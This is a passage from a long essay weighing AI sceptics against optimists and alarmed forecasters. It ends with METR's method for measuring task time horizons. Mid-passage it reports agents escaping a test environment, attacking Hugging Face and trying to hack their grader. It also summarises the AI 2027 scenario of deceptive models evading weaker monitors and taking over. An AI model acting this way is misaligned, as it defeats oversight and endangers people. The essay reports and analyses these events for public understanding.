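The program had only just generated these problems, so nobody could have patched them one at a time. For tasks this simple, the idea that developers have merely fixed published examples is therefore wrong. GPT-5.4 still makes the error, but only at lengths where most people would give up or write a short program. Whether that counts as "robustly solved" depends on the standard. No model or person meets a standard of never failing, whatever the length or wording. If the standard is reliability on problems of ordinary size, Marcus's statement of December 2024 is out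 of date for elementary reasoning, at least when the model reasons before answering. The riddles show that his statement can still hold when the model answers immediately.

### Two ways for a technology to fail

Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, objected more to Newton's view of what sceptics worry about than to his view of the models. He had written in 2023 that a new technology can fail society in two ways. It may work as intended but have unexpected results once people use it on a much larger scale. Or its market may grow until important institutions depend on it, even though nobody has fixed its underlying flaws. Newton's "real and dangerous" camp worries about the unexpected results of success. Karpf thought many of the people Newton accused of calling AI fake were worried about institutions relying on something that doesn't work.

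His example is ShotSpotter, a system that uses microphones on buildings and utility poles to detect gunfire and tell the police where it came from. When the *New York Times* covered it in 2012, people took for granted that it worked and mainly debated privacy, after sensors in one city had recorded a street argument during a fatal shooting. In 2024 the newspaper reported that an audit had found the system was wasting New York police officers' time. According to Karpf, the error rate had always been too high. Police forces spent millions on the system and harassed innocent people, many of them Black, because of false alerts.

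A calculation with invented numbers shows how an apparently accurate detector can send mostly false alerts. Suppose the microphones pick up 1,000 loud bangs in a month, and 20 of them are gunshots. If the system recognises 95% of the gunshots and mistakes 5% of the other bangs for gunfire, it will send 19 correct alerts and 49 false ones. Officers would waste their time on nearly three-quarters of their call-outs, even though the seller could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy.

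Karpf argued that a product that fails in a laboratory is a problem for its investors, but becomes a problem for everyone when governments buy it believing it will improve. He accepted that generative AI works better than ShotSpotter, but argued that its makers are also aiming much higher, because subscriptions at $20 a month won't repay their investment and taking over large parts of medicine, law, education and defence might. Someone can say that a model can't yet replace a radiologist without calling it fake. Karpf added that, judging by Newton's reporting, Newton didn't think generative AI could replace radiologists or lawyers either.

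The comparison with ShotSpotter is limited because language models have improved a great deal since Karpf wrote, whereas by his account ShotSpotter never got good enough. A flaw that rules out a use in one year may be gone the next. The comparison is still a warning about timing. A hospital that buys a system today because next year's model will be better must live with today's errors in the meantime, and perhaps for much longer if its contract ties it to the old version.

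Karpf also argued that mistaken predictions deserve less leeway the more power there is behind them. He wouldn't much mind a founder with no product promising to reform education within a decade, but would look very hard at the same promise if the government were about to spend billions on it. This is a sensible way to decide which predictions to check first, though it doesn't show which are true.

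### What different sceptics doubt

Benjamin Riley's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* is the most systematic attempt to replace Newton's two camps. Riley, who counts himself a sceptic, gave Marcus his own category because Marcus fits several of the others. The remaining eight groups fall under six kinds of doubt. The last column of the table, on whether better models would remove the doubt, is an addition to Riley's scheme.

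| Subject of doubt | What the group believes | Some of the people Riley names | Would better models remove the doubt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Language models have important limits, especially in reasoning or understanding | Melanie Mitchell, François Chollet, Tom McCoy, Simon Willison | Much of it |
| Art | People express something essential in art that a machine can only mimic | Ted Chiang, Jane Rosenzweig | No |
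| Education | AI tempts students to skip the effort that makes them learn | Audrey Watters, Dan Meyer | No, the temptation would grow |
| Power | Companies pursue their own interests with AI at the expense of the public | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Abeba Birhane | No |
| Business | Generative AI has a bad business model and is bad for workers | Ed Zitron, Brian Merchant | Only if customers paid enough |
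| Doom | AI can be useful or harmful but won't kill everyone | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor | No, they might weaken it |

Riley asked of each group whether its members believe that AI is fake or that it sucks. He answered no for every group except the business critics, for whom he answered "Kind of". On the social network Bluesky, he pressed Newton to name sceptics other than Marcus, and Newton named only Zitron and *Pivot to AI*, a site run by two other business critics. Riley concluded that Newton had mistaken one group of sceptics for the whole movement.

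That seems right, but Riley was describing people he knew or read, so we can't tell from his list how common each view is. He also addressed the easier question of whether sceptics think language models are fake. Hardly anyone who studies the models for a living thinks so, but these researchers can still underestimate them. In Riley's summary, the cognitive scientists thought language models were relatively limited at reasoning and at generalising to new problems. That is a claim about capability, and anyone who based it on the models of 2024 should check it against newer ones.

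Newton's charge is almost backwards when applied to the education sceptics. A teacher who fears that students will have a chatbot write their essays assumes that the chatbot can write a passable essay and that students already use it. Riley made the same point when he wrote that nobody would need to worry about this temptation if AI were fake.

### The case against the business

Edward Ongweso Jr. thought "real or fake" was the wrong question. He published his reply, *The phony comforts of useful idiots*, in his newsletter, The Tech Bubble. In passages quoted on a web page called *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots* (2024), he argued that Newton's framework leaves out finances, harms and political economy and relies on press releases and product launches. He wanted journalists to ask why a company offers a particular product and how it fits the company's business model,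 if it has one. He also thought Newton, by focusing on the number of chatbot users, would overlook uses of AI that do serious damage without being popular, such as assassination drones and software for insurers.

The technology critic Paris Marx went further in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*. Marx regards artificial general intelligence as a science-fiction dream, and so disagrees with both Marcus and Newton. Marx recalled that Newton had said he deeply regretted trying to keep an open mind about cryptocurrency. Newton's regret is a fair reason to read his enthusiasm with care, but it is not evidence about language models, which people can test for themselves.

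Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, comes closest to the position Newton attacked. His central argument, in *How Does OpenAI Survive?*, is that generative AI is enormously expensive to build and run and has no mass-market use on the scale of smartphones or cloud computing. He therefore doubted that OpenAI could last once investors' money and cloud-computing credits ran out.

The argument is strongest on costs. Once a company has written ordinary software, an extra user costs it very little, but a language model has to do fresh computation for every answer. If each answer costs one cent to produce, a subscriber who pays $20 a month costs the company $5 by asking 500 questions and $50 by asking 5,000. A better model may attract more subscribers but also lead each of them to use it more, so it doesn't necessarily make the company profitable. Developers can reduce the cost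 of each answer or charge heavy users more, and Zitron's forecast depends on them not doing enough of either.

His suspicion that nobody had a plan also has some basis in history. Merchant, whom Riley places in the same group, recounts that Sam Altman once told an audience OpenAI had no idea how it would make money. Altman said the company would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it to find a way to repay investors. The audience laughed, but he said he meant it.

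By 2026 OpenAI was reporting revenue of $2 billion a month, and Zitron questioned the figure. In Where's Your Ed At he listed discounted subscriptions and several schemes under which OpenAI gives away tokens, the units in which it sells the use of its models. He suspected, though he acknowledged that he had no proof, that the company counts these gifts as both sales and marketing costs. If it did, a gift worth $100 would add $100 to both revenue and spending. Profit would be the same, but the business would look bigger than it was.

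His claim about mass-market use has held up less well. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, which is hard to call anything but a mass market, even if most of them pay nothing. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, objects that Zitron doubts all at once that AI has uses, that the uses are worth anything, that the revenue is real and that companies will build the data centres they have announced. Piper argues that a reader can't tell which of these doubts are plausible. Some of them also conflict. For example, if hardly anyone finds AI useful, the cost of answering users' questions is unlikely to ruin OpenAI.

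A sceptic can doubt AI's finances without sharing the other doubts about it. In Carnegie Endowment's *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, the interviewer, Jon Bateman, asked a leading financial critic of AI whether someone who believes in a bubble must also believe that the technology is bad. The first belief doesn't logically require the second. Britain's trains kept running even though many investors in the railway boom of the 1840s lost their money.

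Zitron has shown little interest in such a compromise. In *Optimistic Cowardice*, which he wrote for Where's Your Ed At a few months after Newton's essay, he accused Newton and his podcast co-host, Kevin Roose, of running a cynical marketing campaign for AI. He said they had done the same for the metaverse and for NFTs, digital collectibles whose prices had collapsed.

### Bender and Hanna's case

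Emily Bender, who helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrots", thinks the idea of AI is itself fake. She and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, made the argument at length in *The AI Con* (2025). According to the publisher's summary, companies use hype about AI to justify taking people's data and replacing meaningful work with worse jobs, while schools, hospitals and governments are introducing unreliable and unjust products. The book's complaint is largely about things that institutions have already installed, although its title could suggest that there is nothing behind the hype.

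In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for an Oxford encyclopedia, Bender (2026) argues that the term was a marketing device from the start. In the 1950s John McCarthy and three colleagues needed a label that would join several unrelated research problems and appeal to a funder. The same label now covers chess programs, face recognition, protein prediction and chatbots. In her view, grouping them together makes separate tools look like one flexible mind and lets the seller of a dubious product borrow credibility from a good one.

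She then explains why chatbots in particular are so convincing. To understand a text, people go beyond the words and work out what the writer must have been trying to say, given what the writer probably knows and believes. This requires them to imagine a mind behind the text, and they do so automatically, even when no mind is there. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA mostly turned its users' statements into questions, and Weizenbaum was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Bender thinks modern chatbots are far more complex but trigger the same reflex.

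This is a good reason to distrust an impression of understanding that comes from conversation, but a much weaker reason to doubt a result that someone can check without imagining anything, such as a program that passes its tests. Bender anticipates part of this objection. She says that claims about a model's capabilities extrapolate from a finite set of test questions and need a theory of why the system produces the right answers. A theory would help to predict where a model will fail. But people routinely establish that a drug works before they know how, and enough fresh tests can establish something similar about a model.

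Bender's claim that these systems are all separate and purpose-built is also less accurate than it used to be. It is true of a protein-prediction program and a face-recognition system, but a single language model can now translate, write software and solve mathematical problems, which are among the abilities that only the label "AI" used to connect. If Newton's charge is that sceptics underestimate what the technology can do, it fits Bender better than Marcus.

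The other half of his charge, that sceptics won't admit how embedded AI has become, doesn't fit Bender. Much of her article is about how organisations use these systems and who suffers for it. She describes the poorly paid workers who label data and correct a system's mistakes, and the shops without checkouts that Amazon ran with the help of workers in India. She also describes officials who avoid responsibility by handing a decision to software. In September 2025, for instance, Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot named Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders, to prevent corruption. Bender replies that if the decisions call for judgement, the officials responsible for making them are shirking their job.

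Neither author softened her position in 2026. In January, Bender answered a charge much like Newton's in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, where she complained that AI's promoters were trying to erase the work of people who resist it. In February, the two dismissed Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as "pure" hype in their newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. The encyclopedia article, published in June, again calls AI a con and cites the book.

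Some sceptics' objections to using AI do not depend on what it can do. Tech Policy Lab's *Duo critically analyzes AI claims in new book* (2025) reports that Bender and Hanna recommend "strategic refusal" and oppose wide use of AI because of its harm to the environment, employment and society. Someone could refuse on those grounds while accepting every benchmark result. But Bender and Hanna also call the models "text extruding machines" and tell people to rely on trusted sources instead. That advice depends on how often the models are right, so it needs rechecking whenever they improve.

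## Those who accept that AI is powerful

Newton wanted sceptics to admit how capable AI already was, but much of the argument is among people who accept this. Optimists, alarmed believers and supporters of the normal technology view agree that current systems can do difficult work and will soon do more, but disagree about how fast society will change and whether people will stay in control.

### The case for large benefits

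The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put the optimists' case most aggressively in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He argued that lasting economic growth comes from technology and that technology comes from intelligence, so machines that add to the world's intelligence should speed up progress in every field. He expected AI to prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. He therefore thought that slowing AI down would kill people, and he called deaths that it could have prevented "a form of murder".

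Andreessen counted only the deaths that caution could cause. If hurrying makes a disaster more likely, caution saves lives too, and he didn't estimate which effect is larger. His firm also invests in AI companies.

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, is more careful. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he also has a financial interest. He wrote that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about benefits. He defined "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do at a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

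Amodei didn't think such a country could do everything at once. Economists use the term marginal returns for what one more unit of something adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei asked how much greater intelligence would add, and listed what might limit it. Cells grow at their own speed, useful data may not exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits change slowly. Particle physicists, for example, already have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, so greater intelligence might not help them much.

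He thinks biology is different. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. He believes that more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. This leads to his central prediction, which Manton (2024) quotes in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, that once powerful AI exists, biology and medicine could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

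Amodei gave several reasons for thinking that talent is the scarce resource. The same few people have often made several of the big discoveries, many of which came from small projects that nobody expected much of. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

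These arguments are reasonable but not decisive. A famous discovery brings a scientist more money and better students, which make a second discovery more likely regardless of talent. And scientists may have spent some of the 25 years waiting for other tools, such as cheap genome sequencing, which is on Amodei's own list of breakthroughs. He accepted that some discoveries have to come in order, but thought most could proceed in parallel.

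By 2026, his forecasts had become more immediate. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, says that powerful AI is likely within a year or two if current trends continue, and that economic growth could then be extremely fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years.

The medical forecast is hard to reconcile with another of his figures. He says that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European approval. At that speed, a cure would have to enter the process by about 2029 to reach patients by 2036, so either AI must find most of the cures very soon or approval must become much faster. Amodei is counting partly on faster approval. Drugs that work better need smaller trials, and he wants regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests.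 But those decisions are up to governments.

### An optimist who wants to slow down

Amodei has always combined these hopes with warnings. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called the arrival of powerful AI a turbulent and inevitable "rite of passage" for humanity. He also criticised "doomerism", meaning treating disaster as certain or thinking about it in a quasi-religious way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was attacking anyone who spoke too plainly about the danger.

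In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a site for sharing models and code. According to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), the models broke out of a closed test environment and reached the internet. Amodei says they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

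Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a deal with authoritarian states. He hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports that Anthropic was already planning to give evaluators desks, badges and company laptops. Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him within a day. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that some readers saw the essay as marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

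Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead and the world would lose the benefits. But he asked for a law that includes speed limits on AI's ability to improve itself. He still counts as an optimist, since he believes the right choices can make the risks very small, though he now describes much the same dangers as the alarmed believers.

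### From automated research to loss of control

The best-known account of how AI could escape human control is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company through these steps:

1. The company trains models to be good at programming and AI research, and uses them to build their successors.
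2. Each generation does more of the research, so the next one arrives sooner. During 2027 AI overtakes the best human programmers, then the best researchers, and by the end of the year it is superintelligent.
3. Nobody can tell what the AI is aiming at. Training rewards behaviour that looks good to whoever is grading it, and an honest model and a model that has learned to look honest can earn the same reward.
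4. The research becomes too fast and complicated for people to follow, so they rely on weaker AI systems to monitor stronger ones. The strongest system designs its successor to serve its own aims.
5. The company's leaders see warning signs but carry on, because a Chinese rival is close behind. The government and the army hand over more and more work. Eventually the AI controls enough factories and robots to do without people, and it kills them.

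The authors also wrote another ending, in which the company stops when it sees the warning signs, goes back to a weaker model whose reasoning people can read, and builds up again. Humanity survives, although a handful of people end up with enormous power. So the authors presented disaster as still preventable if people made different decisions.

The speed of the second step depends on two opposing effects. Better AI makes research faster, but the easiest improvements come first, so later ones take more work. Suppose the first doubling of an AI's ability takes 12 months. Ten doublings would take about four and a half years if each later one took 20% less time than the one before, but 33 years if each took 25% longer. A modest difference in how quickly research gets harder therefore determines whether progress is explosive or steady, and nobody can measure that rate well in advance.

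Some evidence now suggests that the loop has begun. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) cites an assessment by METR, which evaluates AI models. The assessment found that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that most of the current acceleration was probably due to AI itself. This is good evidence for the first step but weaker evidence for the second, because a single jump to a faster pace would look the same as the start of an explosion for the first year or so.

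The Hugging Face attack is relevant to the third step. A model that tries to hack its grader is pursuing a high score instead of what its developers wanted, and *AI 2027* predicted that training would produce this fault. But the models in the scenario also hide lasting aims from their developers and pass those aims on to their successors, and the attack is not evidence of that.

Some of the people closest to the work find the whole chain believable. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", AFP reported. Joe Benton, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, wrote that humanity "may not survive this transition", according to the Associated Press. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the American government to help pace automated AI development.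 Salesmanship is a poor explanation for warnings from people who have just given up their jobs, though Newton's opponents often attribute such warnings to it.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor published the main alternative, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute two weeks after *AI 2027*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and describe it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They expect it to transform the economy over decades. They chose "normal" to contrast with the idea of AI as a separate species, and regretted that some readers took it to mean unimportant.

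They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is a product, and the technology has spread only once law firms widely use the tool.

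Progress at each stage is limited by something different. Invention needs new ideas, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI researchers may be worse than other scientists at finding them. Developing products takes experience. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan said that AI can't learn much more from the internet and now has to learn by doing. But people won't let an unreliable system do dangerous work, so it gains experience slowly, which is why self-driving cars took decades.

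Adoption then happens at the speed people learn. Narayanan cited estimates that 40% of American adults were using generative AI but that only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it. The resulting gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. Both productivity figures are a quarter of the corresponding shares of hours, so the calculation seems to assume that AI made those hours about 25% more productive. Use has grown a lot since then, but the method still helps explain why a product with hundreds of millions of users may barely show up in economic statistics.

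The last stage is the least predictable, because it often requires many people to agree. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious to everyone. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) uses this example to distinguish habits, which change slowly but steadily, from institutions, which may hardly change.

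In the same essay they dispute the popular claim that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology. People who make this claim often cite the fact that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this measures curiosity about a free website, and that a year later the number had apparently only doubled. They add that OpenAI had offered "thinking" models for almost a year before GPT-5, yet fewer than 1% of users tried one on any given day.

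The point about user numbers looks weaker now that ChatGPT has so many more users. The figure for thinking models is better evidence because it measures what people do with AI once they have it, but it was partly the result of an awkward menu for choosing models. Use of thinking models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically, so in this case changing the product removed an obstacle that had looked like human habit.

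### Self-improvement and control

In *AI 2027*, everything depends on whether AI can speed up its own development. Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed this possibility at first, which surprised Alexander. The two explained in the *Guide* that many limits on AI's power lie outside the technology. A model can redesign its own software, but this won't produce the results of a clinical trial or change a law. They also wrote in September 2025 that the field was nowhere close to such self-improvement.

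That last judgement now looks wrong if METR's assessment is right. Narayanan and Kapoor still have some evidence for it. *At a glance*, a list of their essays, includes case studies from August 2026 in which agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. But models that can't do all of the research can still speed it up by helping. Their argument about outside limits doesn't depend on this, though they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve self-improvement.

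Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea. Alexander argued that evolution had no reason to make people as good as possible at something like forecasting, so machines could probably do much better. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability includes the tools people use, and so rises as AI improves. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully beat trained teams of people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In chess, a computer gains from searching far more positions than a person can. They think forecasting offers no comparable advantage, so experts with simple software can already forecast almost as well as is possible.

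They are bolder about safety, writing that people can control AI without first giving it the right values, and that this doesn't even seem particularly hard. They also argued that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than while companies develop it, which gives society many chances to step in. The Hugging Face attack challenges both claims, because OpenAI was still testing the models when they broke out. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a test with a route to the internet is a kind of deployment, and that sealing the test environment better would have been an ordinary fix. This reply would preserve their argument, but it would also mean that AI companies need outside supervision well before they release a product.

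### Can AI speed up the later stages too?

The main objection to the normal technology view is that AI might help to reorganise an office, whereas electricity couldn't help anyone to reorganise a factory. Amodei made a version of this argument before Narayanan and Kapoor published their view. He accepted that obstacles in the outside world would hold powerful AI back at first, but expected it to find ways around them over time. For example, AI might develop laboratory methods that replace slow experiments on animals, or improve clinical trials.

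CFG's *Beyond the AI hype*, a guide for policymakers, adds that AI reaches users over networks and devices they already have. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. In the 1990s people had to wait for computers and internet connections to become affordable, and many first learned to use them at work or at a friend's house, whereas a new AI feature reaches everybody at once. They think this makes AI spread slightly faster but feel dramatically faster, since people must constantly decide whether to use something new.

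Their fuller answer is that AI mostly speeds up the wrong parts of a job. Yascha Mounk's interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), uses software as the test case because AI adoption is furthest along there. Narayanan divides the work into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes checking it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. He said AI now writes most of the code, but the number of employed software engineers is still growing. Engineers have spent the time they saved on the other two parts.

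Arithmetic supports him. If AI does a share *p* of a job *s* times as fast, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. If coding is a third of the job, a tenfold speed-up in coding makes the whole job only 1.43 times as fast, and instant coding would make it 1.5 times as fast. Even with instant coding, engineers would have to cut the time they spend on deciding and delivering by 85% to finish the job ten times as fast.

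But under this formula, the argument would fail if AI could decide and deliver. Mounk asked why it shouldn't learn to do both within three, five or ten years. He also suggested that new companies might organise themselves around AI from the start, and so wouldn't have to persuade existing managers to change. Narayanan called this a key disagreement with critics who share his view of the timing but expect a larger transformation.

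Part of his position is about what people ought to do. He and Kapoor write that many of the limits on AI are external to it "and should be". For instance, someone has to be accountable when software fails, and they don't want companies to hand that responsibility to a machine. The need for accountability is a good reason to keep such limits, but a poor basis for predicting that companies will keep them. A firm that drops human checks may have lower costs, and its competitors may feel they have to do the same.

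The objection is probably strongest in businesses that anyone can enter, such as software or advertising, where a new firm can take customers from an old one. It is weaker in medicine or law, where a new firm needs the same licences as existing firms. Narayanan and Kapoor add that faster work doesn't always benefit society. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce documents more cheaply, each may just produce more of them.

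### Responsible scepticism

In an essay published on 22 November 2026, Williams tries to question the most dramatic predictions without denying what AI can do. He describes a "superintelligence perspective" made up of three claims: that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. He says each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale.

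Williams calls his own position "responsible AI scepticism". He expects slower self-improvement, a more uneven and less powerful superintelligence, and more gradual social change than the believers do. But a responsible sceptic, in his sense, doesn't dismiss models as fancy autocomplete, deny abilities they plainly have, confidently predict that progress is about to stop, or assume that human intelligence has some ingredient that no machine could copy. He includes Narayanan among the responsible sceptics, although Narayanan says he isn't a sceptic.

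One of his reasons is that extraordinary things rarely happen, so a prediction of the fastest transformation in history should start with a low probability. This is sensible, but evidence can raise a low probability quickly. If someone gives the superintelligence perspective a 2% chance, and then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if the perspective is true as if it is false, the odds rise from 1:49 to 10:49, a probability of about 17%. Williams mentions several recent results that might count as such evidence, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician at Anthropic found with the company's model Claude. It is less clear how far these results should move anyone, because someone who believes social change will be slow could also expect rapid progress in mathematics.

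Williams admits that he knows of no argument that refutes the superintelligence perspective, and he thinks the best objections count only against the speed and scale it predicts. If so, the believers are right about where AI is heading, and he argues that the chance they are also right about speed and scale should weigh heavily in public decisions. A sceptic like Williams could support much of what Amodei proposed in September without sharing his timetable.

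### A mistake on both sides

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks people at both extremes forget how long companies take to learn to use a new technology. He argued this in late 2025, after a conference in Berkeley where many participants expected AI to reach human level soon. They imagined models that could take over an office job as easily as a new remote worker could. He wrote that sceptics see companies struggling with AI and conclude that it is useless.

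Lee's main example is a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Marcus had cited in the *New York Times* as finding that 95% of companies' AI pilots brought little or no return. Lee found that the figure applied to custom tools built for businesses. Of the pilots that used general-purpose models such as ChatGPT or Claude, 40% led to successful implementation. Marcus had used the study to argue that companies should concentrate on narrow, specialised tools, so this result is awkward for him. It doesn't refute him, because a badly fitted business tool has little in common with AlphaFold, the specialised program he offered as a model.

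Lee's explanation comes from the economist Paul David, who wrote in 1990 about why computers had not yet made the American economy much more productive. Electric motors went on sale in the 1880s, but factories didn't use them widely until the 1920s. Older factories drove all their machines from one large shaft connected to a steam engine, and replacing the engine with an electric motor made little difference. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the whole building, and it took decades of trial and error to learn how. American productivity grew quickly from 1997 to 2004, around the time many companies finished fitting computers into their work, though Lee admits the cause is uncertain.

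The history is a strong argument against inferring from a failed pilot that AI doesn't work. It is a weaker argument against the alarmed believers, because the first steps in *AI 2027* take place inside an AI company. Its staff already know how to use the models, and they don't have to wait for hospitals or factories to reorganise.

Lee also answers them with an argument from Karpathy. Programmers have always used computers to write better programs, so in a sense self-improvement began decades ago, and economic growth stayed smooth throughout. Lee adds that Meta used one of its language models to prepare training data for the next. He thinks it will be many years, if ever, before companies stop hiring people to oversee the process. But earlier tools left nearly all the thinking to programmers, and the believers' argument is about what happens when AI does the thinking too. METR reported an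 acceleration in 2026, after Lee wrote, which is a reason to doubt that the future will be as smooth as the past.

| Position | AI's present ability | Speed of change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists such as Amodei | Writes most of the code at major AI companies; may soon surpass Nobel prizewinners | Decades of medical progress within 5–10 years of powerful AI | Very good, if people manage the dangers |
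| Alarmed believers such as the *AI 2027* authors | Already helping to build its successors | Superintelligence within a few years | People may lose control and could die out |
| Normal technology view of Narayanan and Kapoor | Good at carrying out defined tasks; people still decide what to do and answer for the result | Decades | As large as electricity's; good or bad depending on how people use it |
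| Responsible scepticism of Williams | High and rising fast | Probably slower than believers predict | A major transformation, but a more gradual and uneven one |
| Lee, in Understanding AI | Impressive, but not close to human level in late 2025 | Years for a company, perhaps decades for the economy | More productive businesses and a profitable AI industry |

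## What current systems can do

Optimists, alarmed believers and supporters of the normal technology view all start from an estimate of what AI can already do. The estimate they cite most often comes from METR, a non-profit that tests models on computing tasks. METR works out how long a task each model can complete, measured by the time a person would need to do it.

Measuring ability in hours of human work avoids a weakness of ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Scores can't pass 100%, so a benchmark stops showing progress once the best models have nearly mastered it. Hours have no upper limit, and most people can picture an afternoon's work more easily than a score.

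### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can score.
2. It pays experienced professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need two, four and eight hours, the task counts as ∛(2 × 4 × 8) = 4 hours long.
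3. It gives a model the tools it needs and runs it six times on every task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.
4. It fits a curve to the results, showing the model's chance of success at each task length.
5. It reads off the length at which the curve passes through 50%, which is the model's 50% time horizon, and does the same for 80%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty. One way to write it is

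*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

A hypothetical model shows how far apart the 50% and 80% horizons can be. Its *h* is 20 hours and its *k* is 0.86. Its chance of success is 80% when (*t*/*h*)ᵏ equals 1/4, because 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 0.8, and this happens when *t* is about 4 hours. The same model would complete 93% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 100-hour tasks, and it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of less than six minutes. With a steeper curve, at *k* = 2, the 80% horizon would be 10 hours.

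The gap for a real model can be wider. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

People often misread these figures. A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long a model can work by itself, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance on two-hour tasks on average, but its chances vary from task to task. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every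 time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

The human times also come from people new to the work. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, who would take longer than someone who already knew the project. So an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

### From seconds to hours

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours.

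METR's estimate of how fast the time horizon grows depends partly on which models and tasks it includes. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled roughly every seven months. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Much of the change came from lower estimates for GPT-4 and higher ones for GPT-5.

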